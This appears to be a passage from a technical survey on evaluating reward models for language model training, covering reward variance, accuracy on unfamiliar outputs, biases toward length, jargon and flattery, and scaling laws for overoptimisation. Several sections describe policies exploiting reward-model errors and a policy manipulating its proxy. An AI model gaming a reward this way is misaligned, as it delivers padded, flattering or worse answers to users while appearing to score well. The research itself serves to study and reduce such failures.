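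In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 judges to choose the better of two stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size. The researchers then trained policies to write stories, using the judges' choices between new pairs as the reward. But when a separate 32-billion-parameter judge rated the results, the verdict-only judges had produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons.

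Training with a more accurate judge could even lead to a worse policy. Further training raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy on the fixed test from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy trained with the improved judge reached a higher peak than the one trained with the original judge, but then declined and was slightly worse by the end of the runs.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the 32-billion-parameter judge may share the preferences of the judges that did better. Like them, it gave only verdicts, and it had the same kind of training. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two groups of judges also learned by different methods, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself makes a judge a worse source of rewards.

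### How an accurate reward can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure these distances by the reward variance, the average squared difference between an answer's reward and the policy's mean reward on that prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

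Suppose a policy gives four answers to the bicarbonate question with equal probability, and two reward models score them as follows. The answers are in order of true quality.

| Answer | Flat scores | Spread-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| About 150, with reasons | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| About 150, no reasons | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| "A partial dose", no figure | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| The full 780 at once | 0.47 | 0.10 |
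| Pairs in the right order | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Variance | 0.0005 | 0.085 |

The flat scores are perfectly accurate, while the spread-out scores reverse the middle two answers. Suppose one update multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r-\bar r}$ and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The spread-out scores improve the policy much more in that update, even though they are less accurate. They raise the best answer from 25% to 35.8% and lower the dangerous one to 16.1%, while the flat scores raise the best answer only to 25.8% and lower the dangerous one only to 24.3%.

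Razin and colleagues prove that this problem is general by deriving a minimum training time for any given gain in true quality, which grows as the variance shrinks. All else being equal, a variance a thousand times smaller makes the minimum ten times longer. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward is therefore always the best choice for best-of-n.

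Group-relative training, however, usually divides rewards by their standard deviation, which would give the two columns above almost the same spread. The paper's proof covers training without this division. Its main experiments used RLOO, a related algorithm, but the researchers report that the conclusions also apply to group-relative training.

Those experiments used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true quality. The researchers trained five reward models to imitate its preferences, using different proportions of answers from the policy and from other models. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They then put all the rewards on a common scale, because otherwise multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold. Four of the six are shown here.

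| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Trained on half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The compressed ArmoRM improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Across all six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass through the training prompts. The average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation, 0.94. Accuracy alone had a negative correlation, partly because the researchers included a reward model they had made perfectly accurate but with low variance. Six reward models are also a small sample.

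High variance isn't enough either. Among four public reward models tested on several policies, training with the one whose scores varied most raised its own reward the most but did not produce the best answers, because the model was inaccurate. Even in the first experiment, a less accurate reward had its greatest advantage early in training. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner than with a more accurate one and sometimes fell.

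The table also shows that testing only on other models' answers can mislead a developer. The reward model in the third row scores higher than the one in the first on those answers, 76.2% to 63.0%, but lower on the answers the policy writes.

### A practical test

A developer can avoid that mistake by drawing test prompts from the same source as the training prompts and sampling as many answers to each from the starting policy as training will use. Errors that the policy makes on its own are better for testing than planted ones. Malik and colleagues compared the two on factual questions and found that reward models were worse at catching the natural errors.

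People with the relevant expertise should then label a sample without seeing the reward's scores. To test a reward model, they can choose the better answer in each pair, and to test a rubric judge, they can mark whether answers meet individual criteria. Four hundred independent labels are enough to estimate an accuracy near 80% to within about four percentage points. Marks on the same answer aren't independent, so it is better to label a few criteria on many answers than all the criteria on a few answers. If two people label part of the sample, their rate of agreement shows how high an accuracy the developer can reasonably expect.

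The labels should reflect what the developer wants from the policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on pairs of generally good answers, only one of which met a particular user's wishes. No model got more than 75.94% right in any of the three subject areas. However, the main test didn't show the models the user's history, so some preferences were probably impossible to infer. The benchmark predicted results on personalised tasks better than earlier benchmarks did. This was partly because the researchers graded those results using the same kind of personal criteria, but a developer's own test can have the same advantage.

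For a rubric judge, the developer should calculate false credits as a share of the criteria that people marked as unmet, separately for each kind of criterion. Labelling extra answers from those with the highest rewards is also useful, because training will make answers like these more common. If false credits are more frequent among these answers than in the whole sample, the judge's average accuracy overstates how accurate it will be during training.

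A developer can measure the spread of rewards without human labels. Scoring each group of answers several times, as Zhang and colleagues did with travel plans, shows whether the differences between answers are larger than the noise in the scores. When several rewards pass these checks, doing a short training run with each and having people judge the results is a better way to choose between them than relying on a difference of a few points on a benchmark.

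## Accuracy on outputs unlike the training data

A test on the starting policy's answers measures how accurate a reward is before optimisation begins. Optimisation then moves the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, and the test may have included few or none of these. In best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000, for example, the developer typically keeps an answer in the top 0.1% of the policy's answers by reward. A random sample of 400 answers has only about a one-in-three chance of containing any of these. Average accuracy on such a sample is therefore almost no guide to accuracy on the answers that selection will pick. Labelling extra high-scoring answers helps, but only with answers that the starting policy can already produce. Reinforcement learning can make the policy often produce answers that it would almost never have written at the start.

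Data is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data on which a reward model or judge was trained or tested. Most rewards are less accurate on such data, but the size of the drop depends on how the data differs.

### New answers, new prompts and new subjects

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes three ways a reward model's inputs can differ from its training data. First, the answers may be of a new kind. For example, Qwen models tend to write long solutions to maths problems, while Llama models write fewer and more structured steps, so a reward model trained on Qwen's solutions may misjudge Llama's. Second, the prompts may be new, as when a reward model trained on ordinary maths problems meets competition problems or questions in another language. Third, the subject may change. According to the survey, Zeng and colleagues found that a reward model trained on maths still worked in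 physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history.

If a reward was trained on answers like those to the bicarbonate question, an infusion timetable would be a new kind of answer, a question about a newborn would be a new kind of prompt, and a contract dispute would be a new subject. A developer can keep the prompts and the subject fixed, but training a model with that reward still produces new kinds of answers.

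Unfamiliar answers also seem to lower accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts do. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a public reward model on the summary comparisons that Stiennon's team had collected. They translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time, and averaged the results.

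| Posts (prompts) | Summaries (answers) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the posts cost the reward model about 9% of its advantage over guessing, and translating the summaries cost it about 30%. Some of that loss may come from the translation program, which could have blurred real differences between two summaries. (Liu and colleagues' survey attributes the 65.7% to random changes of words, but the figure is for translated summaries.)

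The last column shows the average gap between how confident the reward model was in its choices and how often it was right. LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words in the summaries at random, at increasing rates. When they changed a few of the words, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell too and matched accuracy again. The translated summaries behaved like English ones with about 15% of their words changed. A policy in training produces slightly unfamiliar answers before very unfamiliar ones, so it gives the answers on which a reward model's confidence is most misleading along the way.

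The team also tried to detect unfamiliar answers from the size of the reward model's scores. Given one translated and one English example, this method identified the translated one 73% of the time. Catching 95% of the translated examples meant flagging 71% of the English ones too, which is too many false alarms for most uses. The experiments cover one small reward model and one task, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

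### Explicit and implicit reward models

Razin and colleagues measured how well explicit reward models and implicit ones, whose scores come from word probabilities, stay accurate on data unlike their training data. They started from six language models with one to eight billion parameters. They also trained a variant of the explicit kind whose reward is the probability that the language model answers "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. The table gives accuracy on pairs, averaged over the six models.

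| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Explicit, "Yes" variant | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Familiar maths | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths in different wording | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 56.3% | 51.7% |
| Chat | Familiar chat | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 66.6% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% |

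Tests on familiar maths showed no difference between the three kinds of model. When the maths solutions were worded differently, the implicit models' accuracy fell almost to chance, while the explicit models stayed accurate. On new subjects, none of the maths-trained models did well on average, but four of the five test sets in that average are versions of the same chat test. On the fifth, a code test, the implicit models scored 74.0% and the standard explicit models 60.4%.

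The chat results are less one-sided than the maths results. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the answers, and a manual check found that 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the original meaning. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of explicit models from 75.2% to 68.7% and that of implicit models from 64.6% to 57.9%, a drop of six to seven points for each. Razin and colleagues attribute the implicit models' lower starting accuracy to wording too, because new answers on a familiar topic also use different words from the training answers.

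Their explanation, that explicit rewards depend on a representation of an answer's meaning and implicit ones on its exact words, comes from calculating how one training step on a pair of answers changes the score of some other answer. For an explicit model whose internal representations stay fixed, the change is

$$\Delta r_{\text{new}} = c\,\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}\rangle$$

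Here each $h$ is the vector of numbers the network uses to represent a prompt and an answer, $c$ is a positive constant, and the brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. The new answer's score rises if its representation is more similar to the chosen answer's than to the rejected answer's.

For an implicit model, the calculation compares the two answers token by token and weights each comparison according to the tokens. The weight is positive when the tokens match but can be negative when they differ, especially if either token could plausibly have replaced the other. This is because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so training that makes "sure" more likely takes probability away from alternatives such as "certainly", even though they mean the same thing.

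In a small experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement. The training answers used "yes" and "sure" for agreement and "no" and "never" for disagreement. The researchers then tested the models on new wordings, with "certainly" and "absolutely" for agreement and "not really" and "nope" for disagreement. The explicit models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. Random guessing would get about 50%, so training had taught the implicit models to prefer the wrong answer in the new wording.

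This doesn't explain why implicit models often did better on new subjects, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open. The results still favour explicit models for a developer who will optimise a policy against the reward, because training changes the wording of the policy's outputs much more readily than their subject.

### Changing the wording and keeping the ranking

Rewording also affects the leading explicit reward models. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters pairs of answers from RewardBench in 28 ways. Some changes resemble everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases, or a translation into Spanish and back. Others are more artificial, such as adding spaces around punctuation or putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text. The researchers mostly made the same change to both answers, so the better answer should have stayed better even if the change made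 the text slightly worse.

All ten reward models tested became less accurate, and on some of the 28 changes they did worse than guessing. Among the seven that output a score directly, the most accurate model lost first place after 18 of the changes. A ranking on an ordinary benchmark is therefore a poor guide to which reward model's accuracy will drop least.

RewardBench's maths pairs are flawed because the right solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. Razin and colleagues used these pairs to test different wording, so their explicit models' 98.8% accuracy may partly reflect formatting.

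The researchers also trained two versions of their own reward model, and the table shows the accuracy of each before and after the changes. The "steadied" version had an extra term in its training loss.

| Type of prompt | Standard, original | Standard, changed | Steadied, original | Steadied, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
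| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

These averages include some deliberate tricks, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of correct code and "good" to every line of wrong code. Paraphrasing alone lowered the standard version's accuracy by 5 to 12 points. The smaller figure better estimates the drop when a different model writes the answers. The larger drops matter more for optimisation, which reinforces any trick that raises the score.

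The extra term penalises the reward model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. If people rated answer $y$ at $s$, and $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of it, the loss is

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

with $\alpha$ set to 10. Although the training used only paraphrases, it made the reward model steadier under the other kinds of change too. It also cost two to six points on the original pairs, and on safety the steadied version remained less accurate even after the changes. Wu and colleagues then used each version to pick the best of 64 answers. A judge model preferred the steadied version's choices in up to 59% of comparisons, but the judge was the same Llama model that had written the paraphrases, so it may have favoured them slightly.

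A developer can run this kind of test on any reward without human labels by paraphrasing both answers in each pair and counting how often the ranking flips. If the paraphrases kept the meaning and one answer was better than the other, a flip means that at least one of the two rankings was wrong.

### Undeserved reward for length, formatting and flattery

Random rewording shows that a reward is unsteady, but if the reward consistently favors a surface feature, the policy can learn to produce that feature. The benchmark *RM-Bench* (2024) tests for preferences about length and formatting. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each of its roughly 1,330 prompts comes with three right and three wrong answers. Each set of three has a concise answer, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings, lists and other formatting. Comparing every right answer with every wrong one gives nine comparisons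 per prompt. The hard set consists of the three comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that a reward model that looked only at style would get every easy comparison right, where style favours the right answer, and every hard one wrong, where style favours the wrong answer. A model that scored the substance would do well on both. RM-Bench tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat guessing on the hard comparisons. It also found that implicit reward models trained with DPO did better than explicit ones, so explicit models aren't steadier under every change of style. This is compatible with Razin and colleagues' results, because they replaced words, whereas RM-Bench added detail and formatting.

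*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared models' preferences with people's. It studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery (agreeing with the user and praising the question) and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. To add jargon, for example, it changed "healthy blood pressure" to "hemodynamic homeostasis". The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should have affected both. The versions could still differ in quality, so three people also voted on each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers counted a model's preference as a bias only where it differed from the majority vote.

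Models preferred the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. The preference for lists is mostly accurate, since people chose lists about as often, and the four reward models disagreed with the majority on only about 13% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test a confident tone, but jargon may work similarly, because it makes an answer sound expert without making it more useful.

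Three general-purpose models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models chose it no more often than people did, but they still disagreed with the majority of people on 41% of individual pairs. The three judges are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

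The reward models probably learned some of these preferences from small imbalances in their training labels. In a sample of the training data, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers used it. A Bradley-Terry model that learned this proportion exactly would add about 0.18 to the score of an answer with jargon, enough to decide every comparison between otherwise equal answers. Across the five features, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

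To correct the biases, the researchers added training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 23 points for vagueness, 17 for jargon and 3 for length, while their accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement rose by about four to five points for lists and flattery, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did. Developers should therefore check whether a reward model favours a feature more than people do before trying to correct for it.

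### Larger models, varied data and judges that reason

Larger reward models do not reliably keep their accuracy better than smaller ones. Wu and colleagues tested ten models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and the small and large ones lost similar amounts of accuracy.

A more capable base model does help with difficult prompts, however. Liu and colleagues had several language models judge whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct. OpenAI's o3 judged 87% of the maths solutions and 93% of the coding solutions correctly, compared with 57% and 59% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Models that solved more problems themselves were generally better judges, although GPT-4o judged maths much better than it solved it. Even the accuracy of o3, the best judge, fell from 96.5% on a standard maths test to 79.6% on the hardest of the three maths sets.

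More varied training data also helps, mainly with the shifts it covers. Zeng and colleagues improved their maths reward model's performance on other subjects by adding examples from fields such as law, philosophy and biology. The survey also describes a reward model trained on 15 million preference pairs that worked better across tasks. Liu and colleagues doubt that adding data is a general solution, because a developer can't collect examples of every kind of answer a policy might write.

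A reward can also be less accurate on unfamiliar prompts and still be useful. In work by Sun and colleagues that the survey summarises, a reward model trained only on easier maths problems helped a policy with harder ones. A policy trained by reinforcement learning with this reward scored 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for one trained to imitate solutions from the full dataset, including the hard problems.

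Judges that explain their reasoning before scoring are often said to handle unfamiliar tasks better. The survey collects nine comparisons from two research teams. Each compares a reward model that outputs only a number with a judge, built on the same base model, that writes an explanation first. The table shows six of them, all from best-of-n sampling. The policies differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

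| Task | Familiar to the reward? | Score only | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Yes | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| MATH-500, second team | Yes | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| MATH-500, first team | No | 39.0% | 44.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | No | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| GPQA physics | No | 64.0% | 73.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | No | 62.0% | 66.0% |

The judges that explained their reasoning did better in all nine comparisons, by an average of 4.7 points on familiar tasks and 5.4 on unfamiliar ones. Reasoning seems to make a judge more accurate in general, but to do little to reduce the accuracy it loses when the task changes. These comparisons don't test rewording. The reWordBench experiments included three language models acting as judges, which were as unsteady under rewording as the other models, but these judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first.

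The benefit of reasoning also varies by subject. Liu and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 as a judge with and without its reasoning mode. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3% on code but only from 69.4% to 71.0% on maths, and on the hardest maths set the model did slightly better without reasoning.

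## How far a reward can be optimised before quality falls

Optimising a policy against a reward moves it towards answers on which the reward is less accurate, so beyond some point a higher reward may no longer mean a better answer. In 2022, Gao and colleagues were the first to carefully measure that point, and most later work on the question builds on the curves they found.

### A model in place of the human judge

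Gao and colleagues used the six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a "gold" model in place of human judges, to avoid the cost of human judgements at every stage of a run. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy wrote pairs of answers to instructions, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the other 10,000 for testing.

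They then optimised the policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

On average, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, flattened out and eventually fell. Single prompts followed this pattern much less closely. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy chose "A sponge" from ten samples, an answer with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples it chose a description of a tornado, which it scored almost four times as high as the sponge, but the gold score was −0.34. From 30,000 samples it chose a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore rated the pothole slightly above the sponge, which suggests that its scores were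 also far from perfect.

### The two curves and their peaks

The average gold scores followed simple formulas in the distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gain in quality is

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly the reward's errors lower it later. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

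The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero and the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives $\alpha/2\beta$, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) The gain falls back to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \ln d$, so the gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. It falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at the peak, or 7.4 times the divergence there. The formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably doesn't hold for very small amounts of training.

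To turn a distance into a number of samples, a developer needs the KL divergence of best-of-n:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula can be derived by ranking the starting policy's answers by reward from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Best-of-n makes an answer at rank $u$ about $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before, because there are $n$ chances to draw it and the other $n-1$ samples must all rank below it. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the answers that best-of-n keeps gives the formula.

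Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. These values are only illustrative.

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Samples | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. With 150 samples, a developer gets 96% of the peak gain using about a tenth of the samples needed to reach the peak. Losing the whole gain would take 200 billion samples, so that would never happen in practice with this reward model. With a worse reward model, quality would peak and fall after far fewer samples. If β were 0.5, quality would peak at only six samples, with a gain of 0.5, and the gain would be gone by 150.

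Reinforcement learning can move a policy far from its starting point without drawing an impossible number of samples, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. In these experiments, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. With α at 1 and β at 0.4, the formula gives a peak gain of 1.8 at 20 nats, and the gain falls to zero at 148 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results of a later experiment up to n = 60,000 well. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the divergence, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

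### What changed the curve and what didn't

Larger reward models could be optimised further before quality fell. With the policy and the data held fixed, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, and a lower β means a higher peak that comes after more optimisation. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted reward models of every size. These trends let a developer estimate the peak for a large reward model from experiments with smaller ones. A small reduction in β matters more in reinforcement learning, where the peak depends on β exponentially. In the examples above, reducing β by a tenth raises the peak gain by 19% for reinforcement learning and 11% for best-of-n.

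More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Collecting new comparisons helped much more than repeating the same ones. The test loss (0.693 for guessing) was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000. There was weak evidence that reward models with equal test loss withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through size or through data.

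Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for the 1.2-billion-parameter and six-billion-parameter policies, and the proxy overstated quality by almost the same amount, although one might expect a larger policy to find the reward model's errors sooner. The larger policy gained less because it started from better answers. With only two sizes tested, a trend could easily have gone unnoticed.

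The KL penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given divergence either, which is surprising because developers use the penalty largely to prevent overoptimisation. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower divergence, so it worked like stopping the training early. It also let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, so the proxy overstated quality by more. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

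Their formula suggests that retraining the reward model along the way would help more. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, collecting fresh comparisons and training a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gain becomes

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

In the reinforcement-learning example, splitting the distance to the peak into two stages would raise the gain from 1.8 to about 3.0. The team didn't test this prediction. The formula must fail when the number of stages, $k$, is large, because it would let the gain grow without limit.

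### Why random noise is not enough

Independent random noise in a reward slows the rise in true quality without reversing it, and a formula in the 2022 paper gives the size of the effect. Let $X$ be an answer's true quality, $Z$ an independent error and $\hat X = X + Z$ the proxy score. If quality and error both follow normal distributions, the expected quality of an answer with proxy score $\hat x$ is

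$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

This is an ordinary regression line. Its slope is the covariance of quality and proxy score divided by the variance of the proxy score. The covariance equals Var(X) because the error is independent of quality. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of quality, the slope is 1/5, so an answer that scores 5 points above average is on average only 1 point better in quality.

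The slope is always positive, so noise of this kind can't explain the fall in the gold score.

Gao and colleagues call the selection of lucky errors regressional Goodhart, a term from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart's law. They explain the fall in quality by extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation reaches answers unlike the training data and the link between score and quality weakens. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length after the extra text has become padding. They expect this effect to account for most of β, and read the improvement in β with reward model size as a sign that larger reward models are more robust. This explanation is an interpretation, because the experiments didn't separate the possible causes.

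The classification also includes causal Goodhart, where a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, well-informed answers tend to be long, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it better informed. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their laws might not hold for stronger ones. Policies have become far more capable since 2022, so the warning matters more now.

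### Rare but enormous errors

The argument about noise assumes that extreme errors are very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out what happens when errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Financial returns also have heavy tails.

If the starting policy's rewards have a heavy tail, another policy can provably reach any average reward, however high, with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes, by very occasionally writing an answer with an enormous reward. Suppose a policy gives answers with rewards above $x$ a fraction $10/x$ of the time, which adds at least about 10 to its average reward. The table shows the KL divergence this requires if the starting policy exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ (a heavy tail) or $e^{-x}$ (a light one).

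| Reward threshold x | Share of answers above it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

When the reward distribution has a heavy tail, a KL penalty hardly restrains the policy. If the enormous rewards in that tail are errors, the average reward rises by 10 or more while nearly every answer stays the same, so true quality doesn't improve. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If error and quality are independent and both have light tails, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit.

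Heavy tails can also undo the gains from selecting answers whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors have a much heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the selected answers returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. Independent errors can therefore make quality rise and then fall, though in this case never below its starting level.

The team tested whether real rewards behave like this using two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that received unusually high rewards from the larger model. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain only 0.03 points of reward for 13 nats of KL divergence, so the search found nothing like the heavy-tailed case. However, it covered a tiny part of all possible text, and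 the result may not apply to other reward models.

If reward models have light tails, the fall in quality must come from errors that depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues show that such errors needn't be biased. In their example, a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers exactly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones, as often too high as too low. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre answers, so stronger selection picks more of these instead of the excellent ones.

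A reward with a fixed maximum, such as a rubric score between 0 and 1, can't have a heavy tail, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Its errors can still depend on quality, and quality can rise and then fall as a rubric reward is optimised too.

### Direct preference optimisation has the same problem

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO overoptimises even though it trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. For each method, they tried seven settings for how far the model could move from its starting point. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

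The models' win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With the loosest settings, the models performed best only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The 2022 reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in $d$, like the one for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so the data don't favour either formula.

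The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately, and the largest was much less prone to it. The 2022 result was that policy size hardly matters. The results probably differ because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. IPO generally stayed closer to the starting model, and with 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. Adding a length correction to DPO changed the curve but didn't remove the fall in quality.

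Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a dataset contains two comparisons of answers to one prompt, with A preferred to B in one and B preferred to A in the other. The DPO loss is lowest when the two answers have equal implicit rewards. A policy that gives each answer half the time can meet this condition, but so can one that almost never gives either and nearly always writes answer C, which nobody has judged. Ordinary reinforcement learning would score C when the policy wrote it, but DPO never samples from the policy during training, so nothing in the loss discourages C. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the training data.

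### How much more data raises the ceiling

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposed one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

While $K$ is below $\ln M$, allowing more divergence raises the achievable gain. Once $K$ exceeds $\ln M$, the data limits the gain, and further optimisation can bring little except overoptimisation.

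The proof uses a simplified model in which the true qualities of all possible answers are independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. For any policy that chooses answers using the comparisons, the gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

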